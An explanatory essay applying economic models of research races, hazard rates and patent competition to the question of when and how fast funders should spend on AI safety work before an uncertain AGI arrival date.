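# Economic models of research races and innovation timing, applied to the scheduling of AI safety work

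## Timing research against an unknown date

Economists use models of research timing to work out how much a firm, government or charity should spend on research, and when, if the date of a decisive discovery or disaster is unknown. The early models, from the 1960s and 1970s, mostly concerned companies competing to be first with an invention. Over roughly the past decade, people who work on AI safety (research into how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm) have adopted the same methods because they face a similar scheduling problem.

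Safety researchers want results before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but nobody knows when it will arrive. The money, labour and computing power that go into safety cannot go into anything else, and money left in the bank would have grown. A funder who spends everything this year gets poor value, since the hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the tenth, but one who saves for a big push in fifteen years will be too late if AGI arrives in year eight. Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave an early version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned it into a calculation for a single funder, who picks a spending schedule to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

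Economists had studied this kind of problem long before it came up in AI safety. A firm in a patent race pays for research every month without knowing when it will succeed or when a rival will get there first. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, notes that the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a company, Celera Genomics, challenged it in 1998. By the end of the 1980s, the literature on such races was large enough to fill a sixty-page handbook chapter, *The timing of innovation* (Reinganum, 1989). A person saving for old age faces a similar problem because they don't know when they will die, as does a government deciding how much pollution to allow when a catastrophe might follow. In each case, someone gives something up now for a benefit that depends on an event whose date they don't know.

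### Hazard, survival and memory

The basic quantity in all these models is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example for an AI catastrophe. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent, because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed safely.

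The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date. Over a short time dt, a hazard of h removes a fraction h × dt of the remaining survival probability, so the survival probability decays exponentially. Survival to date t has probability e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated up to t, and the chance that the event has already happened is 1 − e^(−H). H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.386.

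If the hazard is constant, the process is memoryless, meaning that time already spent waiting does not change the chance of the event from now on. This is true of the decay of a radioactive atom but not of the failure of a car tyre, which wears out. For research, the assumption is a strong one. If a laboratory's chance of a breakthrough depends only on what it spends today, a team with ten years of work behind it has the same prospects next year as a new team with the same budget. Doraszelski criticises the patent race models of the late 1970s and early 1980s for assuming this, because it means that knowledge has no value to the firms that hold it.

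If the AGI hazard is a constant 10 percent a year, the mean wait is 1/0.10, or 10 years. This is a round figure for easy arithmetic, and it is lower than many current forecasts imply. The chance that AGI arrives within 10 years is 1 − e^(−1), about 63 percent, and the median wait is just under 7 years. The mean is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up. If 10 years pass without AGI, the mean wait from then is still 10 years.

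That last property depends on being sure of the hazard. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives even odds to a hazard of 5 percent a year and a hazard of 15 percent, for an average of 10 percent today. After ten years without AGI, the 15 percent hazard looks less likely, since it would probably have produced AGI by then, and the forecaster's average drops to about 7.7 percent. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, applies the same reasoning to people who do not know how frail they are, for whom each year survived is evidence that they are less frail. Progress has the opposite effect, because the hazard should rise if AI comes closer to AGI every year.

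### The chance that safety comes first

Let safety research be a memoryless process too, with a success rate of s a year, and let the two processes be independent. The chance that neither has finished by date t is e^(−st) × e^(−ht), which is e^(−(s+h)t). Given that, the chance that safety succeeds in the next instant dt is s × dt. Adding up the product over all dates from now on gives

P(safety first) = s/(s + h).

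No matter when the first of the two events happens, the odds are s to h that it is the safety result.

If safety research succeeds at a constant rate of 5 percent a year and AGI arrives at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that safety comes first is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Safety research would take 20 years on average, twice the expected 10 years until AGI, but it can still finish first this often because memoryless waiting times vary widely.

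A common assumption is that research speed grows with the square root of effort, so doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Gan assumes this for the research that makes AI more capable. If safety research follows the same rule, doubling safety effort raises s from 5 percent to about 7.1 percent, and the chance that safety comes first from 33 to about 41 percent. Quadrupling effort raises s to 10 percent and the chance to one half. In this example, halving the AGI hazard from 10 to 5 percent, with s still at 5 percent, also raises the chance to one half.

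A safety programme that starts d years from now can finish before AGI only if AGI has not arrived by then, which has probability e^(−hd). If AGI has not arrived, the programme has the same chance of finishing first as one starting today. Starting one year late cuts the overall chance of finishing first from 33 to 30 percent, and starting five years late cuts it to 20 percent.

### A hazard works like a higher discount rate

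The factor e^(−hd) has the same form as ordinary discounting. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones, and a rate of r multiplies the value of a benefit d years away by e^(−rd). If the benefit is also lost when the event comes first, the two factors multiply to e^(−(r+h)d), so a constant hazard has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. At a 2 percent discount rate, a benefit ten years away counts for 82 percent of its undiscounted value. With the 10 percent hazard included, it counts for 30 percent.

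The idea goes back to *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965), which models a person who does not know when they will die. The model weights the satisfaction from spending at each future date by the probability of being alive then. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains that a person in this model discounts the future at a rate equal to the mortality rate plus their own rate of preference for sooner over later. The reason, given in *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?* (Leung, 2000), is that savings are useless to someone who dies sooner than expected. Leung assumes that people do not want to leave a bequest, and a fund that exists only to pay for safety research before AGI is in the same position.

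The rule holds only under certain conditions, some of which matter for safety funders. Barro and Friedman (1977) showed in *On Uncertain Lifetimes* that the extra discounting cancels out if people can buy life insurance and annuities at fair prices. A saver can then sign away whatever is left at death in return for a higher income while alive, and the higher return exactly offsets the risk. The equivalent for a safety fund would be a partner who pays it extra every year until AGI arrives and then takes over the remaining money. Without such a contract, the hazard counts in full. Bommier objects to the adding-up itself, because Yaari's sum cannot represent a person who especially dreads a life both short and poor. Such a person will want to spend early by more than the hazard alone would justify, so the hazard understates the right adjustment. Halevy's point about learning also applies if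 the hazard is uncertain, since the added rate then falls as years pass without the event. The rule also requires that savings lose their use when the event comes, which is not so in some models of natural resources.

Cotton-Barratt adds to the discounting case for early work by arguing that if AGI arrives early, less total work gets done, so each extra piece matters more. On this argument, if nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/x, where x is all the effort the problem will ever receive. In 2015, a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed, at the median, that AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the five decades after that, but that the later scenario would draw ten times the resources. After Cotton-Barratt also allowed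 for it being easier to tell what will be useful soon, extra work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at the later scenario. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, work on the later scenario was instead about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses varied enough to reverse either result, so the 1/x argument is more useful than the estimates.

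### Choosing a whole path of effort

A funder in this position has to plan how much effort to make at each future date if AGI has not arrived by then. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder decides how much to spend each year on research and how much on influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns interest. Such problems belong to the branch of mathematics called optimal control. Its main tool is the first-order condition, a test for a best plan, which no small change can improve.

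Suppose the funder in the race above chooses a single level of effort and pays for all of it at the start. Call the present effort one unit, and let coming first be worth 32 times the cost of a unit. At one unit, a little more effort returns about 3.6 times its cost, so the funder should do more. At four units, the last bit of effort returns exactly its cost, and any further effort returns less, so four units is the best choice. Safety then comes first half the time.

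Suppose a fund has a fixed budget that earns no interest, and its research output each year is the square root of that year's spending. Output counts only if it comes before AGI, which has a constant hazard of 10 percent a year. On the best spending path, the last dollar spent at each date adds the same expected output, since otherwise the fund could gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar spent in year ten has only a 37 percent chance of being in time, so it must buy 2.7 times as much research as a dollar spent today. With square-root returns, that happens once spending has fallen to about 14 percent of its starting level. The fund therefore spends its remaining budget at a rate of 20 percent a year, twice the hazard. If savings earn 5 percent a year, the rate drops to 15 percent.

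If the fund recalculates after five years without AGI, it gets the same percentages, so it has no reason to change its plan. Halevy proves more generally that a person who updates beliefs correctly has no reason to abandon the original plan if and only if their pure preference for sooner over later is constant, however the hazard changes over time.

In Doraszelski's race, an extra dollar of research raises a firm's chance of discovery now and adds to a stock of knowledge that helps it later. The firm spends until these two gains together equal the cost of that dollar. In a memoryless race the second gain is zero, because past research doesn't affect the chance of discovery.

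The economic models differ mainly on four questions, and these differences determine how much of each model applies to safety work.

1. What is the deadline? It may be a rival's patent, a death, a catastrophe or the arrival of AGI, and its hazard may be constant, rising or unknown.
2. Who sets it? In the running example nobody does: the 10 percent is simply there. AI laboratories can move the real date. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), halving the share of research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1.
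3. What is lost when it arrives? Yaari's consumer loses all use of the savings. The loser of a patent race may still earn something by imitation if patent protection is weak. Cook and Corlouer let the chance of a good outcome rise gradually with preparedness, so half-finished safety work still buys something.
4. Does past effort count? If it does not, a late start costs only the risk that AGI arrives during the wait. If it does, as in Gan's model, where safety knowledge builds up and protects every later AI system, a late start also means facing those systems with less knowledge in stock.

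## One firm spending against a rival's discovery

In the 1970s, Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz published a series of papers about a firm that wants to develop a new product before a competitor does. *Timing of innovations under rivalry* (1972) assumes that the firm knows what it would cost to finish by any given date, that earlier dates cost more, and that only the competitor's date is uncertain. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974) makes the amount of work uncertain too. Safety researchers face both kinds of uncertainty. *On the Degree of Rivalry for Maximum Innovative Activity* (1976) returns to known costs to study how the strength of the competition changes the speed of development.

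### The 1974 model

Let z be the firm's progress so far and u the speed at which it grows. The firm spends f(u) a year to progress at speed u, and each equal increase in speed costs more than the last. The square-root rule from the previous section is one example.

The firm does not know how much progress the project needs. Kamien and Schwartz write F(z) for the firm's probability that a total of z will be enough. F(z) implies a completion rate s(z), the chance that the next unit of progress finishes the project, given that the first z units did not. This is a hazard rate per unit of work rather than time, so the chance of success per year is s(z) × u. Kamien and Schwartz assume that s(z) starts at zero and never falls as work accumulates.

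The model represents rivals only by a probability distribution over the date when one of them first succeeds. P(t) is the chance that some rival has succeeded by date t, and h(t) is the corresponding hazard rate, which never falls over time. P(t) may level off below 1, leaving some chance that no rival ever succeeds. The firm's actions do not affect h(t).

If the firm finishes first, it collects a prize worth R at that date, however late it is. If it finishes second, it gets nothing. It stops spending as soon as anyone succeeds, so it pays for the later years of its plan only if the race lasts that long. With a discount rate of r, the firm chooses its spending path to maximise the sum, over all dates up to a planning horizon, of

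e^(−rt) × [1 − P(t)] × {R F′(z) u − f(u) [1 − F(z)]}

The first term in the curly brackets is the prize times the chance of finishing at that moment. The second is the cost of the work times the chance that the firm still has work to do. Both terms are multiplied by 1 − P(t) because they matter only if no rival has succeeded yet.

Whenever the firm is spending, the best path satisfies

f″(u) u′ = s(z) [u f′(u) − f(u)] + [r + h(t)] [f′(u) − R s(z)]

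f′(u) is the marginal cost of speed and u′ is the rate at which the speed changes, so the left side is how fast the marginal cost is rising. The right side is the firm's net gain from briefly putting off a small unit of progress. The delay saves interest, and it saves the whole cost of the unit if the race ends in the meantime. But that unit might have finished the project, so waiting also delays the prize, gives the rival more time to win it and prolongs the running costs. If the two sides differed, the firm could do better by moving some work earlier or later.

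### Why spending rises

At the start, s(z) is zero and the condition reduces to f″(u) u′ = (r + h) f′(u), so speed must rise. Kamien and Schwartz prove that it keeps rising until somebody succeeds or the firm reaches its horizon. It rises partly because later spending costs less in expectation, since the firm may never have to pay it, and partly because the work becomes more productive as the completion rate climbs. If the completion rate fell because years of failure made the firm doubt that the project was feasible, spending might fall too. Spending on AI safety might fall for the same reason if the field began to suspect that its problem had no solution.

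The pattern is easiest to see if the firm knows exactly how much work the project needs. The completion rate is then zero until the last unit, and the short form of the condition holds throughout. With square-root returns, speed grows at the discount rate plus the rival's hazard, r + h, and spending grows at twice that rate. If the discount rate is 2 percent and the rival's hazard is 10 percent, spending grows at 24 percent a year, compared with 4 percent without a rival.

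### What a stronger rival changes

*Information Acquisition and Innovation under Competitive Pressure* (Barbos, 2010) describes the trade-off in the 1976 paper, where developing a product slowly costs less but raises the risk that the rival finishes first. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) summarises the result for a firm with perfect patent protection. As the rival's hazard rises, the firm's development time either lengthens throughout, or first shortens and then lengthens.

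The known-work case can produce both patterns. Suppose finishing in four years at an even pace would cost as much as the prize is worth, and finishing in eight would cost half as much. With square-root returns and a 2 percent discount rate, the best plans are as follows.

| Rival's hazard per year | Share of the work done per year at the start | Planned years to completion | Chance of finishing first | Expected profit as a share of the prize |
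|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 16.6 | 100% | 51% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.8 | 37% | 9% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 12.6 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 23% or more | none | no project | none | 0 |

A moderate rival makes the firm hurry because delay increases the risk of losing the race. Against a strong rival, the firm will probably lose whatever it does, so it spends little at first and speeds up only if it is still in the race years later. The planned time is shortest when the rival's hazard rate is about 11 percent. If the discount rate were above 13 percent, the firm would hurry so much even without a rival that adding one would lengthen the project.

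The 1974 paper has a related result for the case where the amount of work is unknown. Kamien and Schwartz consider two firms that are identical except that only one expects rivals, and compare their speeds at the same amount of progress. The speeds cross at most once. If they cross, the firm with rivals is slower before that point and faster after it, and it reaches that point later. Kamien and Schwartz could not establish whether the speeds do cross. In the example above, they cross after 18 percent of the work if the hazard is 20 percent. The firm with a rival reaches that point in year 6, and the firm without one reaches it in year 3.4. With a 10 percent hazard the speeds never cross, and the firm with a rival is faster at every stage.

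The proof of the crossing result relies on Kamien and Schwartz's claim that extra accumulated progress can never reduce the expected value of what is still to come, but this claim is false if the completion rate levels off. The clearest case is memoryless research with a constant s and a constant rival hazard. Success then brings R but ends a race worth v to the firm, so the firm sets f′(u) = s(R − v). A stronger rival lowers v, so the firm works faster from the start. If a funder pays for such research as it goes, a nearer deadline never makes it better to work more slowly early on.

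The result changes again if the firm pays the whole cost at the start. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, a firm that treats the rivals' hazard as fixed spends more in response to stronger rivals only if its own hazard is at least the rivals' hazard plus the discount rate. The formula s/(s + h) from the previous section shows why. Raising the yearly success rate of safety research from 5 to 6 percent adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance that safety comes first if the AGI hazard is 5 percent. It adds only 2.4 points if the AGI hazard is 1 percent, because safety would probably have come first anyway, and 1.6 points if it is 50 percent, because AGI will probably come first either way.

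### Starting and stopping

Kamien and Schwartz show that a project is worth starting only if, at some level of progress, R × s(z) exceeds f′(0), the marginal cost of speed at zero speed. A project that meets this condition may still not be worth starting. The rival's hazard does not appear in the condition, but it lowers the expected value of every plan, so a rival can stop a firm from starting a project it would otherwise have taken on.

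However, a rival does not make the firm abandon a project halfway. In the example, the firm refuses to start if the hazard is 23 percent or more, but once it has done half the work, it would carry on at any hazard below 98 percent. The past spending is gone either way, and finishing the remaining half costs only a quarter as much as doing the whole project in the same time. On this reasoning, a safety funder who learns that AGI is much closer than expected should cut new projects well before nearly finished ones.

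This covers only a rival that the firm foresaw. The firm's path is a contingency plan, and Kamien and Schwartz point out that if any of the data change, the firm must solve the problem again from its current position. The assumption that h(t) never falls suits a forecaster who thinks that AI comes closer to AGI every year, but not one who is unsure of the hazard and lowers their estimate of it as years pass without AGI. Kamien and Schwartz left the case of a falling hazard for later work.

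### From the rival to AGI

This becomes a model of safety work if the firm is a safety funder and the rival's discovery is the arrival of AGI. The stock z is then safety knowledge, F(z) is the funder's beliefs about how hard the safety problem is, and R is the benefit of having a solution in time.

Of the early economic models, this one is the closest precursor to safety scheduling because its deadline is random and the decision-maker cannot control it. Economists came to see this lack of control as a defect. Barbos objects that the firm adjusts its pace to the rival, but the rival never responds to the firm. Reinganum calls the approach decision theory rather than game theory, and builds a model in which rivals respond to each other.

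The model's defect, that rivals do not react to the firm's spending, is close to an accurate description of a safety funder's situation. AI companies are not competing for the funder's prize, so they have no reason to hurry just because safety research speeds up. The description fits less well for the other races that Kamien and Schwartz mention at the economist Thomas Schelling's suggestion, such as the search for the North Pole and the effort to decipher the ancient script Linear B, because everyone in those races wanted the same prize. Cook and Corlouer's model, which they used to conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on AI risk, also has a single decision-maker facing an uncertain date.

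Assuming a single decision-maker is a simplification. The forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also treats all safety donors as one decision-maker. Real donors may disagree about the hazard, or hold back in the hope that others will pay.

#### When the prize arrives

A firm earns R on the day it finishes, but a safety result is worth nothing until AGI arrives. If AGI has a constant hazard rate h and the discount rate is r, the wait has the same effect as multiplying the prize by h/(r + h), which is five sixths when h is 10 percent and r is 2 percent.

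This changes the result at low hazards, because a firm with no rival still wants its product, while a funder who is sure that AGI will never come has no use for a safety result. With the numbers from the table, the funder's project is worth starting only if the AGI hazard is between about 0.2 and 21 percent a year.

#### What happens to unspent money

Spending rises in the 1974 model partly because the firm keeps any money it has not spent when the race ends. The same reason applies to a donor with other good uses for the money after AGI, but not to a fund that exists only to pay for safety research before AGI.

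Suppose such a fund has a fixed budget that earns no interest, and it knows how much work its project needs. Its best plan is to finish as early as the budget allows, which under square-root returns means spending the same amount every year. In the previous section's example, the fund's spending fell at 20 percent a year because each piece of research was valuable by itself, so the fund had reason to do as much as possible early. The rising path is therefore not a general argument for saving safety money until later.

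#### Finishing second

Kamien and Schwartz call the zero payoff for second place a restrictive assumption that simplifies the analysis. Their 1972 paper let latecomers profit as well. In that paper, no firm finds it worthwhile to develop a product if infinitely many rivals can copy it immediately. Reinganum reports that in the 1976 paper, more rivalry always delays innovation if imitators earn something.

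The zero payoff fits safety research better than it fits most firms, because nobody would be left to use a safety method completed after a fatal catastrophe. But the catastrophe need not coincide with the arrival of AGI. In Gan's model, safety research still reduces risk during takeoff, the months between AI that automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the main scenario, a month of research at the usual share of computing power cuts every later hazard by 8.3 percent, so eight months of research halve the hazard. A project that is half finished when AGI arrives may therefore still be worth completing.

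Safety work finished after the takeoff period has no value in Gan's baseline, even if the takeoff went well. Gan assumes no danger after that point because an AI still under control could help align its successors. If that is too optimistic, late safety work is worth more than the baseline implies.

#### Moving the date

In the 1974 model, the firm cannot affect when its rival succeeds, but AI laboratories can change when AGI arrives. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a laboratory running at full speed that takes one percentage point of its computing power from capability research delays AGI by about 0.11 months, or three days. An outside funder may also have some influence, for example by paying for work that persuades governments to slow development.

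If spending can lower h, it has a benefit that the 1974 condition leaves out, because it protects the value of all the work still to come. In the funder's version of the example, permanently lowering the AGI hazard from 10 to 5 percent raises the value of the best plan from about 5 to 10 percent of the prize. Safety research may instead bring AGI forward if it makes AI systems more useful to customers, and the funder should count that against the research.

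Kamien and Schwartz end by showing how to make the rival hazard depend on firms' choices. If n identical firms solve the same problem independently, each faces a rival hazard of (n − 1) × s(z) × u, which comes from the other firms' spending.

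## Patent races in which past work gives no advantage

Between 1979 and 1982, economists replaced Kamien and Schwartz's rival, which does not respond to other firms, with firms that each choose their spending based on what they expect the others to do. Loury published the first of these models in 1979. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption about costs and reversed one of Loury's main results. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, asked how competition affects the speed of research and the risks firms take in it. Reinganum then let firms change their spending during the race.

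In the basic model described in Reinganum's 1989 survey, identical firms look for the same invention. The first to succeed gets a patent, the others get nothing, and no firm learns from another's research. Success is memoryless, so past work gives no firm an advantage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* says that such a contest "is not a 'race' because no firm can ever pull ahead".

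### Why firms race too fast

Suppose a firm spends x a year and has a hazard rate of success h(x). Its rivals' hazard rates add up to H, the discount rate is r, and the prize is worth V on the day the firm wins. The firm's position doesn't change until someone succeeds, so its place in the race has the same value, v, every day until then.

Since a hazard works like a higher discount rate, a steady yearly amount that stops when the race ends is worth that amount divided by h + H + r. The firm wins V at the rate h and pays x a year. Writing m for H + r, the rivals' hazard plus the discount rate, this gives

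v = (V h − x)/(h + m)

As in the previous section's memoryless example, each unit of hazard is worth V − v because winning ends the race, and the firm raises its spending until

h′(x) × (V − v) = 1

where h′(x) is the hazard that one more dollar a year buys.

When two such firms compete and one wins, the other loses its place in the race, which was worth v. The winner has no reason to count that loss, but a planner who owned both laboratories would. At the speeds the firms choose, a unit of hazard is therefore worth V − v to a firm but only V − 2v to the planner, so the planner would slow both laboratories down.

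*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) calculates the effect of competition for two firms with a 5 percent discount rate. In equilibrium, each firm's hazard rate of discovery is 0.167 a year, compared with 0.085 under the plan that maximises their joint profit. The race produces a discovery after three years on average, while the joint plan would take almost six. The firms' combined profit in the race is 12 percent below the maximum.

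Loury proved that when firms pay for their research at the start, each one also spends more than a planner would choose. Each firm's budget already maximizes its own profit, so a slight cut would barely reduce that profit, but it would raise every rival's profit.

Loury found a second source of waste: too many firms enter the race. Firms keep joining as long as they expect a profit, and each one ignores how much it lowers the other firms' chances of winning. If returns to research diminish from the first dollar, a small entrant can always expect some profit, so the number of firms grows without limit. If a laboratory needs some minimum size to work well, entry stops at a finite number of firms, which is still too many.

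Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. In their model, the market may produce research that is too fast and takes too little risk. Risk here means uncertainty about whether a line of research will work, not danger to the public.

These comparisons count only the inventors' profits, but most inventions also benefit customers and other researchers. Doraszelski cites 1977 case studies by Mansfield and colleagues of 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the firm. Gilbert's survey of competition and research likewise reports that studies find higher social than private returns. The theory therefore shows that racing raises spending, but not that firms in general do too much research. However, Doraszelski mentions that some firms build "patent fences" around an invention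 that stop others from improving on it.

### Paying up front or paying as the work goes on

Loury and Lee and Wilde disagree about what happens to each firm's spending when more rivals join. Loury's firm makes a single payment at the start, which fixes its hazard for good. Lee and Wilde's firm pays every year until somebody succeeds, and it may also have a fixed starting cost. If x now stands for the single payment, the value of Loury's firm is

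V h/(h + m) − x

In Lee and Wilde's model the cost x is inside the fraction, so a higher m reduces both the expected cost and the expected prize, whereas in Loury's model it reduces only the expected prize.

The square-root rule from the earlier sections makes the difference easy to calculate. Let the hazard be a√x. With yearly payments, the firm's best spending solves a x + 2m√x = aVm, which gives

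√x = [−m + √(m² + a²Vm)]/a

With a single payment, the best amount x solves 2√x (m + a√x)² = aVm instead. The table uses a = 0.05 and a prize of V = 1,600.

| Rivals' hazard plus discount rate (m) | Best yearly spending if the firm pays as it goes | Best single payment at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 117 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 205 | 149 |
| 0.71 | 501 | 200 |
| 2 | 857 | 141 |
| 5 | 1,167 | 49 |

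Yearly spending rises all the way down the table, because stronger rivals lower v and the firm stops paying if it loses. The single payment rises and then falls. As Loury's condition in the previous section implies, it peaks where the firm's own hazard equals m, which in this example is near m = 0.71. Beyond that point the firm will probably lose, and it can't recover the payment.

These figures describe one firm's response to a given m, but in a full equilibrium m depends on what the rivals choose. Among n identical firms, the rivals' combined hazard is n − 1 times the firm's own, so with two or more firms and a positive discount rate, m is above the level at which a firm's spending peaks. Loury therefore concludes that each firm spends less as the number of firms grows. If the discount rate in the example is 5 percent, two firms spend 200 each, three spend 176 each and five spend 126 each.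 The discovery still comes sooner with more firms, after about 8.5 months on average with two and 4.3 months with five, because the extra firms more than make up for the smaller budgets.

With yearly payments, the same two firms spend 728 a year each, and adding a third raises each firm's spending to 1,030. A planner running the two laboratories would spend 34 a year at each. The firms spend so much more than the planner because the prize is very large compared with the cost of research, and a planner who discounts at 5 percent loses little by waiting.

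Laboratory size after entry also depends on whether firms pay for research up front, as in Loury's model, or yearly, as in Lee and Wilde's. In Loury's model, if research has increasing returns at small scale, entry leaves each firm too small to get the highest hazard rate per dollar. In Lee and Wilde's, firms end up larger than the size that would do so. Reinganum considers yearly payment more realistic, since firms can stop work when a rival gets the patent, and would do so.

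### What a nearer AGI date does to the safety budget

For a safety funder, the arrival of AGI replaces the rivals' success in the model. If the funder does not discount the future, m is the hazard rate of AGI's arrival, and a safety result is worth the same whether it comes one year or ten years before AGI. The funder and the AI developers are not identical firms in one contest, so Loury's equilibrium result does not apply, and the funder may be on either side of the peak.

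For the first section's funder, who pays up front, the best payment peaks at four units when the AGI hazard is 10 percent. It is 3.6 units at a hazard of 5 percent and 3.5 at 20 percent. If the funder instead pays year by year, and one unit a year buys the same 5 percent hazard of success, the best budget rises with the AGI hazard. It is 0.38 units a year at 5 percent, 0.47 at 10 percent and 0.54 at 20 percent.

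Whether a nearer AGI date calls for more safety effort depends on how the funder pays. If the funder pays by the year, a nearer date raises yearly spending but lowers the expected total, because payments will probably end sooner. In the example, expected total spending falls from 4.7 units at a 5 percent hazard to 2.3 at 20 percent.

Safety work has both kinds of cost. Training newcomers, founding an organisation and buying chips resemble Loury's single payment, because they are worthwhile only if there is enough time left to use them. Salaries for experienced researchers and rented computing power are closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly cost. A funder who comes to expect AGI sooner and is already past the peak should spend less on training programmes and more on researchers who can start now. A funder who thinks AGI is distant and safety research is likely to finish first has reason to spend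 more on both.

A fund that can use its money only before AGI has a fixed total to spend, and an earlier AGI date can change only how quickly the fund spends it.

### Reinganum's race with a last day

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, each firm chooses one level of spending and keeps to it. Reinganum models the race as a differential game, a game in continuous time where each player's actions change a quantity that builds up, in this case each firm's knowledge. A strategy sets a firm's speed of work for every date and every combination of its own and its rivals' knowledge. In equilibrium, no firm would gain by switching to a different strategy.

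The game ends on a date T, known to every firm, which Reinganum calls "Doomsday". T can also be the day when firms that have not succeeded decide the invention is impossible and give up. A firm working at speed u has a hazard of λu, and its cost is u²/2, discounted at the rate r. The patent has a present value of P, no matter when the firm wins it.

Reinganum found the equilibrium exactly, which is rare for games of this kind. With n firms and a perfect patent, every firm works at the speed

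u(t) = 2λ(n − 1)P e^(rt) / {2n − 1 − exp[Pλ²(n − 1)(e^(rt) − e^(rT))/r]}

Although the rules could depend on everyone's knowledge, the formula contains only the date, because success is memoryless.

Speed and spending rise until the last day. The reason is easiest to see with a discount rate of zero. A firm that wins today gives up its chance of winning later. That chance is worth a good deal when the end is far off and nothing on the last day, so the firm gains most from success at the end. Suppose each of two firms has a hazard of success of 50 percent a year by the last day. They work at 69 percent of their final speed five years before the end and at 84 percent one year before. Since cost grows with the square of speed, their spending five years before the end is about 47 percent of its final level.

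With a later end date, firms work more slowly at every date because they spread their work over a longer period, but they plan more work in total. Doraszelski attributes the rise in speed over time to the end date and to the firms discounting their costs but not the prize, which makes later work cheaper for the same reward. If there is no end date and the prize is discounted too, firms work at a constant speed.

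Adding rivals raises every firm's speed at every date before the last, which agrees with Lee and Wilde. On the last day, the number of rivals makes no difference. In the same example, ten firms work at 95 percent of their final speed with five years left. A firm with nine rivals is unlikely to stay in the race for long, so it has little reason to hold back.

The results change if losers can copy the invention. In Reinganum's model, copying is free and immediate, and every other firm gets a smaller reward than the winner. A larger reward for copying slows all firms at every date before the last. Even if copying pays as much as inventing, no firm simply waits for another to invent, because its rivals might all fail before the end date.

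When every firm can sell the invention, more rivals may reduce effort because they split the market after the discovery. In Reinganum's example, the firms sell in a simple market with no production costs. Each of two firms earns 44 percent of what a monopolist would, and each of three earns 25 percent. Adding a firm then makes every firm research more slowly at every date. With infinitely many firms, research stops, as in Kamien and Schwartz's 1972 paper.

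Reinganum's model assumes that the patent is worth the same whenever it is won. This fits a safety result that will be used on a fixed day better than it fits a product, since a firm that wins in the first year can sell for longer than one that wins in the tenth. If AGI were certain to arrive in ten years, safety methods ready in year two and year nine would protect the same systems. With the same final hazard of 50 percent a year, a lone safety team in the model would work at 44 percent of its final speed five years before the end, and its spending would be about a fifth of the final level. One year before the end, it would work at 80 percent of its final speed.

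The assumption that AGI arrives on a fixed day fails. If the AGI hazard were constant, a safety team would have no last day to speed up for, and with yearly payments its best budget would stay level. If the hazard were rising, the budget would rise too, because each year the team would have fewer future chances to succeed and so would give up less by succeeding now. The advice to start slowly and finish fast therefore depends on an accurate forecast of when AGI will arrive.

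### Losing a patent and losing to another safety team

Safety teams often publish their methods, so a team still gets the solution when someone else solves its problem first. An AI developer, though, may lose customers and investors when a rival succeeds. The result that firms race too fast depends on firms losing out in this way.

Doraszelski shows exactly when two firms do too much or too little research, assuming that the invention's total value equals what the firms receive. They do too much if the loser's payoff is less than v, the value of still being in the race, and too little if it is more. In the second case, a firm is better off if its rival succeeds today than if the race continues. With the same costs as before, but with both firms receiving the full prize as soon as either succeeds, each firm's hazard rate is 0.073 a year, while the best joint level is 0.129. The discovery takes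 almost seven years on average, instead of about four under the joint plan.

A faster rival makes a firm hurry if losing is bad, but ease off if losing is better than continuing the race, since the rival will probably do the work. Safety funders ease off in this way when they cut a programme because another funder has started a similar one. Even two funders who both care about the whole public benefit will each do somewhat too little if they count only their own costs, because a success by one also saves the other money.

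Safety researchers can still race, because they compete for credit, jobs and grants, and a result that another group published last month earns little of these. Two teams may then hurry to finish the same paper while nobody works on a less fashionable problem. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, studied two firms that choose between a traditional research method and an innovative one whose promise is uncertain. With patents, the firms duplicate too much of each other's work on the innovative method, unless they are equally good at exploiting it. Without patents, they make the same choices as a cartel would. Sharing results should therefore reduce wasteful overlap in safety work, as long as the rewards for coming first are small.

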